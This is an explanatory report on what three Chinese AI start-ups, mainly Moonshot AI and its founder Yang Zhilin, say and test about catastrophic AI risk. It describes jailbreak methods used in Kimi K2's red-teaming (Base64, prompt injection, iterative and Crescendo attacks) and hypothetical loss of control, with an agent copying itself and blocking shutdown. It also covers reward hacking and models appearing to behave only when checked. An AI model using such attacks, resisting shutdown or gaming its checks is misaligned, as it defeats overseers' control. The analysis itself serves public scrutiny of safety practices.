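# What Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun say about catastrophic AI risk

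## The three companies and the risks in question

Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun are Chinese start-ups that train large AI models and say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though each founder uses the term somewhat differently. All three grew on venture capital, and the Chinese press counted them among the "six little tigers" of the country's model industry. Two of the other tigers, Baichuan and 01.AI, have since stopped competing in general-purpose models, according to *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet 节点财经.

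American developers with the same goal, including Anthropic and OpenAI, say publicly that AI of this kind could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. The three Chinese companies have a mixed record of discussing these risks, which differs a good deal from one company to the next, although a common view holds that they say nothing about them.

### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023, though the Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the date as April in *月之暗面Kimi将以投前500亿美元估值洽谈IPO前最后一轮融资，有望最快6个月内赴港上市* (2026). Yang studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google and Meta. The company's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

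Moonshot's main product is the chatbot Kimi, which runs on models of the same name. The company sells subscriptions to consumers and access to the models to businesses. In July 2026 it launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world at the time, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

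Investors valued Moonshot at $300 million in 2023 and $4.3 billion at the end of 2025. Alibaba led an early round of more than $1 billion, and the state-owned carrier China Mobile joined a later one. 凤凰网's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 6 October that the last private round valued the company at about $50 billion. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 and may raise up to $5 billion. In September, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that it was also considering a listing in Shanghai. *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* (Osawa) cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, published after K3's release, that Moonshot had filed its Hong Kong application confidentially. A confidential filing keeps the draft prospectus, including its list of risks,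 out of public view until late in the process.

Yang set out the company's aims in a February 2024 interview, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Asked whether an AI company should pursue AGI or a hit product, Yang answered that "they are both goals in themselves". Yang wanted to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with the commercial sense of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and thought that a company that neglected its users might never reach AGI. Yang also said that the next generation of AI must "unplug the data cable", meaning that it would keep improving on data it generated itself for as long as it had electricity.

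### MiniMax

Yan Junjie left his job as a vice president at SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, to start MiniMax in Shanghai in December 2021. According to Turing Post, an AI newsletter, Yan's conviction about AI dates from a 2014 internship at Baidu, where speech recognition improved smoothly as engineers added data and computing power.

MiniMax has targeted consumers from the start. Its app Talkie lets people chat with fictional characters, and Hailuo AI generates video. It also develops general-purpose language models, including M1 and M2. By January 2026, the company had served more than 212 million users with a staff of 385 and earned over 70% of its revenue abroad, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*.

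The games studio miHoYo, maker of Genshin Impact, was an early backer of MiniMax. After seven funding rounds, MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. Its shares rose 109% on the first day, valuing the company at more than HK$90 billion (about $11.5 billion). 节点财经 reported that by June its market value was close to HK$150 billion and it was working on a second listing in mainland China. To list in Hong Kong, MiniMax had to publish a prospectus describing the risks to its business.

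The company's slogan is "Intelligence with Everyone". Yan told interviewers that "AGI must serve ordinary people, including the elderly and children", and argued that it must handle speech, images and video as well as text. Yan also describes a coming stage in which AI steadily outperforms the average person and its error rate falls from 20–30% today to about 3%. This standard of reliability is more modest than some definitions of AGI imply.

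### StepFun

Jiang Daxin, a former global vice-president of Microsoft, founded StepFun in Shanghai in 2023 and is its chief executive. Yin Qi, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, became chairman in January 2026. StepFun also names AGI as its goal. It calls its strategy "AI + devices" and builds models into phones and cars rather than competing mainly for chatbot users. The company says its models run on more than 42 million devices, including phones from OPPO, Honor and ZTE.

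StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 and nearly $2.5 billion in May. Its backers include Tencent and a Shanghai state investment company. The Wall Street Journal reported that StepFun was preparing in June to apply for a Hong Kong listing and that leading investors had proposed a valuation of up to $12 billion, according to 凤凰网's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). StepFun's 2025 revenue was nearly 500 million yuan (roughly $70 million).

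On 4 December 2026, Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao cited reports in *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026) that StepFun had suspended its planned listing after the downfall of Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Infinigence AI, another start-up backed by Shanghai state money, reportedly did the same.

### Which risks are at issue

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass deaths or the failure of essential systems. One possible cause is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. Another is misuse, in which people use an AI system to do serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Content safety is a separate concern and means preventing a model from producing text or images that are illegal, offensive or politically forbidden.

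A coding agent is a model that can run commands on a company's computers. If an operator orders it to stop, and it instead copies itself to another machine, carries on and blocks every attempt to shut it down, the operator has lost control. If a criminal tells it to break into a hospital's network and it obeys, the model has done what its user wanted, and the problem is misuse. If it writes a racist joke, or a passage about Chinese politics that the censors forbid, that is a content safety failure.

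Developers use the word "safety" for all of these, so readers can learn very little from a statement such as "we take safety seriously". A model can refuse every forbidden political question and still help with the break-in. Good results on content tests, even thorough ones, are therefore poor evidence about catastrophic risk.

### What a developer can publish, and what it cannot take back

Developers describe their models in several kinds of document. A technical report explains how a developer built a model and how the model scored. Its readers are mostly other engineers, and it may not have a section on safety. A system card accompanies a model's release and reports its safety tests and remaining risks. A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might commit not to release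 a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

Unlike a system card, a framework commits a developer to rules. A developer can report alarming results in a system card and still release the model without breaking a promise. Outsiders can hold a company to its framework, provided that the rules are specific enough for someone to notice a breach.

Testing before release matters more for these three companies than for most because all of them publish open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with the hardware run and alter a model. MiniMax first did so in early 2025, and Yan has said that, with hindsight, it should have been open from the start. StepFun released Step 3.7 Flash openly in May 2026, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026). Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, allowing developers to download, modify and host the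 model freely, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026).

K3 had launched about ten days earlier. During that time Moonshot could still have watched how people used the model, blocked an account, changed the model's behaviour or withdrawn it. Publishing the weights ended most of those options. Moonshot can take down its download page and publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines or make anyone install the new one. People who hold the weights can also train the model further, and a modest amount of training can stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

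K3's size limits who can run it. Even in a heavily compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A cloud company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could still run it, and copies already released cannot be recalled.

### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to every statement, model and pledge:

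1. Does the company speak of catastrophic risk? A founder's interview, a technical report, a stock-exchange filing or a signed pledge can all count. General talk of "responsible AI" does not, unless it refers to harm on that scale or to a loss of control.
2. Does it test for it? A relevant test measures, say, whether a model can help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, or whether it evades its overseers. A count of how often the model refuses offensive requests is a content test.
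3. Does it publish the results? An outsider needs the scores and enough of the method to judge them. A sentence reporting that the company carried out an evaluation is not a result.
4. Does it bind itself to act on them? This takes a stated rule: if a model shows a given ability, the company will do a given thing. A promise to write such a rule some day is worth less than the rule.

The same company can have different answers to these questions. A founder can speak seriously about extinction and run no tests. Engineers can measure a model's hacking ability because customers want security tools, then publish the score as a selling point without mentioning danger. A company can sign an international pledge and never refer to it again. A yes to one question does not make up for a no to another, so a single verdict of "silent" or "concerned" tends to mislead.

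### What silence and translation can hide

A company's silence about catastrophic risk is weak evidence about what it believes, and the less readily a worried company would speak up, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried company would publicly say it was worried half the time and an unworried one a tenth of the time. An observer who started at even odds and heard nothing should still put the chance of private worry at about 36%. If a worried company would speak only a fifth of the time, the chance is 47%, close to the even odds the observer started with. Silence is stronger evidence when someone asked the company directly, or when the company left the subject out of a kind of document that normally covers it.

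These companies probably keep much of what they discuss private. Moonshot's spokesperson did not reply when reporters asked about its July funding round, and the valuation became public through unnamed people who knew of the deal. A company that won't confirm its valuation is unlikely to publish its internal debates about whether to release a model. But this silence could just as easily hide indifference to risk, and outsiders can't check a test that hasn't been published. Public commitments are useful partly because outsiders can judge whether a company kept them without knowing what its founder believes.

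The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese executive who mentions *AI anquan* may mean runaway systems, hackers, data leaks, national security or forbidden content, but an English translator has to pick one word. Choosing "AI safety" can make a remark about censorship sound like one about catastrophe, and choosing "AI security" can have the opposite effect.

Selective quotation can mislead readers as much as a bad translation. In the February 2024 interview, Yang said that for a model that almost never made things up, "interpretability wouldn't even be necessary". Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its answers, and many researchers hope to use it to detect dangerous intentions. Quoted alone, the remark sounds like contempt for a safety method. But Yang was talking about factual errors, and had begun the same answer with "Building a system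 that people can trust is important". It is fair to criticize the answer for overlooking that an accurate model can still have aims its operators would reject, but that is different from saying Yang does not care.

Statements also go out of date. 腾讯财经's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值* reports that Yang told staff in a letter on 31 December 2025 that Moonshot was in no hurry to go public. By the following July, the company had sent its investors a resolution to list. Its position on such a concrete matter changed within seven months, so an interview from early 2024 is weak evidence of what Moonshot thinks about catastrophic risk at the end of 2026.

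## Yang Zhilin's answers about danger, 2024 to 2026

Interviewers have asked Yang Zhilin about the dangers of AI several times since February 2024, and in January 2026 he raised the subject himself in a talk to Chinese AI researchers. He named no danger in his early answers. He later acknowledged that AI might threaten humanity, but he has never treated that as a reason to slow down.

### Trust, society and self-improving models

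The February 2024 interview with Overseas Unicorn, the newsletter of a Chinese investment firm, was mostly about how a start-up could overtake OpenAI, but two of its questions came close to discussing danger.

The interviewers said that Anthropic puts great weight on interpretability and asked Yang for his view. He said that a model that never made things up would not need it and that, in ChinaTalk's translation, "interpretability is fundamentally about trust". Elsewhere in the interview he used "trust" in a commercial sense. He measured the long-term value of an AI product by how much personal information people would give it, and thought they would give more to an AI that felt like a friend. Someone worried about loss of control needs a different kind of trust, based on evidence that a system will still obey when it could get away with disobeying, and a perfect record on facts doesn't provide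 that evidence.

Yang added that a model's written reasoning is a form of interpretability. He also said that alignment, making a model's behaviour match what people intend, follows a scaling law, so developers can solve it if they find the right data. He had factual errors in mind, and the view is reasonable for those, because people can spot an error, label it and train the model not to repeat it. This approach works less well for a model that has learned to behave only while someone is checking, because more data from the same checkers may make it better at appearing to behave without changing its aims.

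Later the interviewers described AGI as a gamble costing hundreds of billions of dollars and asked whether Yang had considered its ultimate effect on human society. He was surest that productivity would rise. He said a piece of software today holds the fixed intelligence of perhaps a thousand programmers, while a future one might hold that of a million people and improve every day. He also expected culture and values to shift. Fewer people might work for money, and more of life might move into a "spiritual" or virtual world. Yang mentioned no harms, although many listeners would find such a decline in paid work alarming.

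He also predicted, unprompted, that models of the GPT-6 generation and beyond would be able to improve themselves completely and so pass the limits of human ability. By 2026, he said, a developer might use ten times as much computing power to generate data with a model as to train on that data. In this kind of self-improvement, the model makes its own training data, but people can still choose the design and run the experiments. It is narrower than recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, with less and less human work. People who fear loss of control worry about both, since each takes human judgement out of the process that shapes the next model. Yang presented self-improvement as a remedy for shortages of data and energy and as a way past human limits, and he mentioned no danger in it.

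### Three direct questions from Tencent News

Eight days later, on 29 February 2024, Tencent News ran a much longer interview by the journalist Zhang Xiaojun. Moonshot had about 80 employees, was raising money and had not yet matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

Zhang asked what Yang thought of Geoffrey Hinton's repeated calls for AI safety. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Yang replied that Hinton's concern showed great confidence in how far the technology would advance, and called him the opposite of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Zhang had just asked about LeCun's argument that language models could not learn how the real world works. Yang was therefore comparing the two men by how much they believed in the technology.

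The inference is sound as far as it goes, since anyone who fears being outwitted by AI must expect it to become very capable. But Hinton claimed both that AI will become more capable than people and that nobody knows how to keep such a system under control. Yang addressed only the first claim, which he already agreed with. A moment later he put the chance that scaling would ultimately fail at about zero. His opinion on control would have been more informative.

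Yang had said that the most successful AGI company would be bigger than any company today. Zhang then asked what Yang would do to protect humanity if he ran that company. Yang answered that the preconditions for thinking about this were still missing. He said Moonshot was "definitely willing to cooperate" with others in society, including by putting more safety measures into its models.

The question was arguably premature, but Yang's own timetable weakens that defence. A company of 80 people whose model trailed GPT-4 had little to test for catastrophic abilities, and detailed plans for governing a superintelligence might have been worthless. But in the same interview Yang expected "some degree of AGI" within three years, and AI that keeps improving without human data in two to three years, possibly sooner. On that schedule the preconditions would arrive by early 2027. Dangerous-ability tests,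 computer security and rules for halting a release all take time to build, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both published first versions of their frontier safety frameworks in late 2023.

Yang's promise of "more safety measures" is too vague to check. He gave no date, named no measure and did not say what kind of safety he meant, so a better filter for forbidden content would fulfil the promise.

Near the end, Zhang asked what Yang would least like to see if AGI kept developing as it was. Yang didn't name a bad outcome. He said he was rather optimistic and believed AGI could help human civilization reach its next stage. Zhang had also asked what he feared most about starting a company, and Yang said he didn't fear much and that you just have to charge ahead.

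When asked in this interview whether the past year had made him anxious, Yang compared Moonshot's work to building a rocket, with daily discussions about which fuel would make it go faster "and how to prevent it from exploding". The explosion probably stood for the failure of the project, although out of context the line could suggest that he was preoccupied with catastrophe.

### "No matter who achieves AGI"

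In November 2024 Moonshot launched k0-math, a mathematical reasoning model, and Yang took questions from the press. Asked about the competition between Kimi and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, he said he would rather focus on users than rivals, and that AGI would be "a great outcome" no matter who achieved it.

Yang was being gracious about a competitor, and it would be unfair to treat his answer as a considered theory of AI risk, but it does fit his earlier answers. Someone who thought that a careless developer could lose control of AGI, or that a malicious one could use it for conquest, would find it hard to say what he said, even out of politeness. At the same event Yang said that AGI was still at an early stage, so he may have thought such dangers too distant to be relevant to a product launch.

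### After Kimi K2: "you can't say that there is no risk"

His next recorded answer, which is franker, comes from a 90-minute interview. The AI Corner, an English-language newsletter, summarized it in ten points in *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, posted in July 2026. The newsletter introduces Yang as the head of the lab behind Kimi K3, but in the interview he discusses Kimi K2, a model from July 2025, as his latest work. The interview also refers to one from a year earlier in which he compared Moonshot to a climber on an unknown snowy mountain, an image from the Tencent News conversation. It therefore most likely dates from 2025 and shouldn't be read as his view after K3.

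The interviewer asked whether AI would destroy human civilization. "I don't think so," Yang answered, but he added that "you can't say that there is no risk" and that there was plenty people could do. The English is rough (elsewhere the newsletter quotes him as saying "Cloud" for Claude and "scaling load" for scaling laws), so the exact words may not be reliable, but the meaning is clear enough. Yang had earlier declined to name a danger, and he now accepted that the end of civilization was possible.

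According to the newsletter The AI Corner, Yang described AI as a magnifier of human civilization rather than a replacement for it. He said it would speed up science by shortening the twenty or thirty years a person now needs to master a subject. He divided the meaning of human life into creation, experience and love, and expected AI to eventually take over most creative work, but not experience or love. He also expected that the economy would need years to adjust and that society would have to rebuild the way people earn a share of what it produces. These answers are about jobs and purpose, and the newsletter's conclusion that Yang sees a "survivable risk" goes further than anything it quotes from him.

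Yang also touched on alignment when he compared running a company to reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results and lets it find its own way to them. He said the trouble is that you are "easily hacked", meaning that people, like models, learn to hit the target without doing what the target was supposed to measure. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it is one of the main reasons some of them expect trouble with very capable systems. Yang said he had not found the right balance with his own staff. He understood the problem well and had experienced it first-hand, so it is unlikely that he passes over loss of control because the idea is unfamiliar. The summary does not record him extending the comparison from misbehaving employees to an AI that its makers can't correct.

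By then Yang was reading David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, which expressed his wider optimism. He thought two of its ideas deserved to be carved in stone: that problems are inevitable and that they can be solved. This is an incomplete reply to catastrophic risk, because a problem that can be solved in principle can still kill people who don't find the solution in time.

### The AGI-Next talk

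On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, another Chinese model developer, held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. Yang's talk was almost entirely technical. He explained how Moonshot had doubled what its models learned from each piece of training data, how it had kept a trillion-parameter model stable during training, and how a new design let models handle long documents faster.

Two passages bear on control, although Yang did not present them that way. He told the audience that he could not solve 99% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, while his model got 45% of them right. After two or three hundred steps of work, he said, it could solve problems he did not understand, and its answers were correct. He offered this as good news, and it is. But people know the answers are correct only because the test comes with an answer key. If a model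 designs a drug or rewrites a company's security software, there is no key, and a supervisor who can't follow the work has to trust it without checking. Yang's 2024 view that an accurate model needs no explanation has the same problem.

He also said that making a model means creating a worldview, which includes deciding what values an AI should pursue. Alignment researchers would agree, but Yang was talking about taste, and he cited Steve Jobs. He wanted future Kimi models to have more style, so that their output would not be interchangeable the way electricity from Shenzhen and Beijing is.

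Yang closed by talking about danger. The fullest English version of his remarks is a machine-translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026). He said he often talked with Kimi, and recounted one exchange. Everyone in the field was working towards AGI or artificial superintelligence, he said, which might bring a future of exploring the universe together, "but it could also pose a threat to humanity". By his account, Kimi replied that AI is more than an ordinary tool and can extend human understanding to cancers nobody can cure, to energy and to badly designed social institutions. It said development should continue despite the risks, because "giving up this development means giving up the limits of human civilization". It added that every technological breakthrough carries risks, that people might manage AI's risks well along the way, and that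 "we cannot stagnate out of fear".

In the phrase "giving up the limits", "the limits" means the highest point civilization could reach. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates it as "the upper bound of human civilization". In English, "giving up the limits" sounds like removing a constraint, which is nearly the opposite of what Yang meant. The "I" in the transcript's "my answer is that I would still choose to continue" is probably the chatbot Kimi rather than Yang, because ChinaTalk reports that he was quoting his conversation with it.

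Yang endorsed the argument, whoever the "I" is. He called the answer enlightening, then immediately said he hoped Moonshot would continue from K4 and K5 to K100 over the next ten to twenty years. The argument is no stronger for having come from Kimi, because Moonshot trained the model, Yang wrote the question, and a different prompt might have produced the opposite answer.

### The argument that fear must not halt progress

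Put in order, the case runs as follows:

1. AGI could threaten humanity.
2. It could also raise the highest point that civilization can reach, by solving problems people can't solve alone.
3. To give up developing it is to give up that higher point.
4. All breakthroughs carry risks, and people may be able to manage these as they go.
5. So development should continue, and fear is no reason to stop.

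Yang and his critics agree about the threat, but he did not say how likely it is. The strength of the rest of the argument depends on whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in three.

A critic can accept all of Yang's examples of AI's benefits and still deny that they require the kind of system he is building. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast episode about choosing between autonomous AI and controllable AI. The episode also raises the question of whether anything important needs general intelligence. A specialized model that predicts how a molecule will behave can help cure a cancer without being able to run a company or resist its operators. Yang could fairly answer that some problems are not specialized. Redesigning social institutions, his own example, takes a broad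 understanding of people, and general models have proved useful in many fields that nobody trained them for. Still, the benefits arrive only if people stay in control, so they can't be weighed against the danger as though the two were independent.

The weakest step in Yang's argument is the one from stopping AGI development to losing civilization's upper bound, because it treats a delay as if it were permanent. Suppose, with invented figures, that building AGI now carries a 10% chance of ending civilization, and that doing ten years of safety work first would halve that risk. Over the next thousand years, going ahead gives an expected 900 years with AGI (0.9 × 1,000), and waiting gives about 940 (0.95 × 990). Over the next fifty years, going ahead gives 45 and waiting gives 38. The two options are equal at 190 years. On these numbers, someone who cares mostly about people alive today, including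 cancer patients who can't wait a decade, should side with Yang, but waiting better serves the upper bound of civilization, which is the value he invoked.

If Moonshot alone stopped, its American and Chinese competitors would carry on, and civilization would lose very little. Yang's premise makes sense only for humanity as a whole, whose alternative to racing ahead is an agreement. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) discusses that option with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Such an agreement may well be impossible to reach or enforce. That would be a good reason for Yang to continue, but it differs from the one he gave.

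People have managed the risks of most technologies by making mistakes and correcting them. In the K2 interview, Yang described AGI as "a direction" rather than a single step, and this belief gives him some ground for expecting the same with AI. If abilities arrive one at a time, developers have a chance to learn from each model before the next. But *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recalls how wrong experts can be about a new technology. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, the first full-scale American test of a thermonuclear bomb, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the fuel would stay inert. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation.

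Yang could cite Castle Bravo in his favor, since the physicists survived, found the error and did not repeat it. But a loss of control over AI might allow no second attempt. An AI system that can resist correction could try to stop people from finding its faults. Its makers also know less about it than the bomb's designers knew about lithium. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode with Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses on AI systems being "grown" rather than "crafted". Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody specifies the drives it ends up with. Experience with today's models will help only if stronger ones fail in similar ways, which may happen, though Yang gave no reason to expect it.

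Yang's argument about fear would justify Moonshot continuing whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 50%, because "All breakthroughs carry risks" is true in both cases. A drug company accepts that all medicines carry risks but still ends a trial when enough patients die. Following that rule isn't fear, and it doesn't bring medicine to a standstill. Yang would need to say what finding would make Moonshot stop training a model or withhold it, but he didn't at AGI-Next.

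### Zhongguancun and after

On 25 March 2026 Yang gave a keynote at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology conference in Beijing. Li (2026), in *杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案*, gives its title as "Open-source AI: accelerating the exploration of the upper limit of intelligence". Yang defined building large models as turning more energy into intelligence, and urged the field to challenge technical standards that are about ten years old. In January he had spoken of the upper limit of civilization and acknowledged risk. The March title refers to the upper limit of intelligence instead, and the speech Li reports is about efficiency.

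He also spoke to the state-run newspaper China Daily during the forum. In *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*, Yang predicts that the bottleneck will shift from model ability to how fast companies can build "token factories", data centres that produce AI output in bulk. (A token is the small unit of text that a model reads and writes.) As AI agents take over productive work, he says, their tokens could become "equivalent to GDP", and the technology could multiply economic output several times or even by orders of magnitude. The article doesn't mention danger, but it is a short news story that seldom gives the questions, so the omission is much weaker evidence than his replies to Zhang Xiaojun.

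Yang's case for open models is more revealing, because he had changed his mind. In February 2024 he told Tencent News that it would probably be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to release it openly, and that companies that were behind did so because their models were worth little anyway. By March 2026 he was arguing that open models could come to dominate because more developers would build on them, and that China's openness could speed up innovation worldwide. Releasing weights is the least reversible decision Moonshot makes, and the one that most affects misuse. Both times, Yang argued on grounds of competition. He might have weighed the danger in private, but he did not give it as a reason for or against release in either statement.

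Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, about four months after the forum. Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026), a profile from 9 September, recounts Yang Zhilin's decision to found Moonshot. He saw late 2022 as a turning point in history, when good internet data, mature computing infrastructure and effective training methods came together. His answers about danger all date from before K3, so they are a poor guide to how he sees that model. Moonshot's decision to limit a dangerous ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro is more recent evidence of the company's position.

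### How far his position moved

Yang has expected AI to be very powerful from the start. In 2024 he expected software with the intelligence of a million people, and models that would improve themselves beyond human ability. In 2026 he talked about an economy many times larger. He is not one of the founders who keep quiet about catastrophe because they think AGI is a marketing slogan.

Yang has become somewhat more willing to acknowledge danger. In February 2024 he answered a question about Hinton's warnings by praising the technology, and called another question premature. In the K2 interview he accepted that there was some risk to civilization. At AGI-Next he told his peers, with no interviewer pressing him, that the technology they were all building could threaten humanity. His practical conclusion did not change. He has not publicly distinguished a system that escapes control from one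 that criminals misuse, or given a probability for either.

Interviewers asked Yang at least five questions about AI's effect on society or its danger to humanity, in three long conversations for Chinese audiences, so a lack of questions doesn't explain why he has said so little. His evasions in 2024 are therefore better evidence than silence would be that he was not very worried. They are still limited evidence, because he was raising money at the time and a founder looking for investors has good reason to sound cheerful.

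## Safety testing in Moonshot's reports, from Kimi K2 to K2.6

Moonshot's model reports are better evidence of what the company checks before a release than Yang's interviews are. In July 2025 Moonshot published a test of how well Kimi K2 refused harmful requests. Its announcements of K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 in April contain no safety results, although it advertised both models as able to work for long periods without supervision. An outside team tested K2.5 and reported in April 2026 that it refused weapons-related requests less often than American models of similar ability.

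### How Moonshot trained and tested K2

Moonshot built K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, to work as an agent that uses software tools and writes code over many steps. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao, Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's safety training and a safety test. Yang is one of the paper's listed authors.

For the training, staff wrote prompts by hand about common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One AI model then rewrote the prompts to get past K2's refusals, for example by presenting a request as role-play or academic discussion. K2 answered, and another model judged whether the attack had worked. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model refuses only the most obvious form of a request.

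The test was a form of red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. The team used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts, to cover 47 topics in five groups:

- **Harmful content**, such as hate speech, self-harm and radicalization.
- **Crime**, which ranged from copyright violations and illegal drugs to cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons.
- **Misinformation**, a broad group that also took in political opinions and chatbots that exceed their authority.
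- **Privacy**, mostly the exposure of personal data.
- **Security**, including malicious code and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions.

The team made some requests plainly and disguised others. It encoded the text as a string of letters and digits (Base64), or added instructions meant to override the model's rules (prompt injection). In an iterative jailbreak, software keeps rewording a request until the model gives in. In a Crescendo attack, a conversation starts harmlessly and escalates. Human reviewers also checked the results. K2's pass rates, in percent, were as follows:

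| Group | Plain request | Base64 | Prompt injection | Iterative jailbreak | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 98.04 | 100 | 93.14 | 92.16 | 64.71 |
| Crime | 100 | 96.97 | 75.76 | 57.57 | 56.06 |
| Misinformation | 97.28 | 98.48 | 98.39 | 63.97 | 85.71 |
| Privacy | 100 | 100 | 88.33 | 76.67 | 96.67 |
| Security | 77.84 | 82.93 | 87.80 | 43.90 | 68.29 |

K2 nearly always refused plain criminal requests, but it complied with more than two in five when the attacker was persistent. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which are also Chinese open-weight models, took the same test. Against iterative jailbreaks, K2 had the best score of the four on harmful content, where the others scored 67% to 75%, and the worst on privacy, where the others scored 93% to 100%. It tied with DeepSeek-R1 for last on security.

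The samples were small. Bai and colleagues generated three prompts per topic for each attack, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese. The crime group has eleven topics, or 66 prompts at six each, and K2's scores under the disguised attacks fit that total (57.57% is 38 out of 66). A score in that range has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Against iterative jailbreaks, K2's lead over DeepSeek-V3, which scored 21%, is too large to be luck, but its lead over Qwen3, which scored 53%, could easily be luck.

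Chemical and biological weapons therefore accounted for only six prompts under each disguised attack. A model that complied with one such request in ten would still pass all six about 53% of the time. The team published no separate score for weapons, so a reader can't tell how many of the 28 failures under iterative jailbreaks involved weapons rather than other topics, such as film piracy.

Moonshot acknowledged that human review made the results partly subjective, and that some prompts lost their meaning after repeated rewriting, so a model could pass because the question no longer made sense. It also wrote that tests involving external tools suit agents better and "may have limited relevance" to base language models. That is a strange reason to discount such tests for K2, because its main selling point was its skill with tools.

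These scores are now history. Moonshot has replaced K2 several times, and they say little about how its current models behave.

### The dangerous abilities K2's test left out

Bai and colleagues called their safety evaluation "comprehensive", but it measured only whether K2 would help with something harmful, not whether its help would be useful. For open weights, the usefulness of the help matters more, because retraining can remove a model's refusals but leaves its knowledge.

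The team did not test whether K2 could guide someone through growing or modifying a pathogen. It tested how K2 responded to requests for malicious code, but not whether K2 could break into a system by itself. One of the 47 topics was "excessive agency", a chatbot's tendency to go beyond its authority. Nobody reported testing whether K2 would copy itself to another machine or evade a shutdown.

Moonshot expected that K2 might claim to have followed an instruction when it hadn't, so it added a check for such claims during training. It also trained a separate model to spot factual statements without supporting evidence. Both are useful precautions against a model learning to earn rewards dishonestly. But the K2 report gives no figure for how often K2 made false claims, and describes no test of whether it would hide its aims from the people overseeing it.

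Bai and colleagues did measure one ability that matters for recursive self-improvement, which is reproducing published AI research. On the coding part of PaperBench, which tests this ability, K2 scored 27.8%, against 43.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They listed the result with other coding scores and drew no conclusion about safety from it.

Moonshot also compared K2's general abilities with those of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but included none of these companies' models in its safety comparison. Its figures therefore don't show whether K2 refused dangerous requests as reliably as Claude did or much less reliably.

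### K2 Thinking: ability tests from the US government

Moonshot released K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. In *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot advertised that the model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row "without human interference". The first detailed figures on the model's hacking ability came from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested it later that month.

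On CVE-Bench, which involves exploiting known flaws in web applications, K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 65.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 solved 66.7%. On Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, K2 Thinking solved 40.0%, GPT-5 73.5% and Opus 4 46.9%.

Criminals could already download other open models, so comparing K2 Thinking with those models is more relevant to what Moonshot added to the available hacking tools. K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on CVE-Bench (50.5% to 42.2%) but lost to it on Cybench (40.0% to 49.5%). CAISI judged K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 overall. The release therefore probably made little difference to what a capable attacker could do, though this was known only after Moonshot had published the weights.

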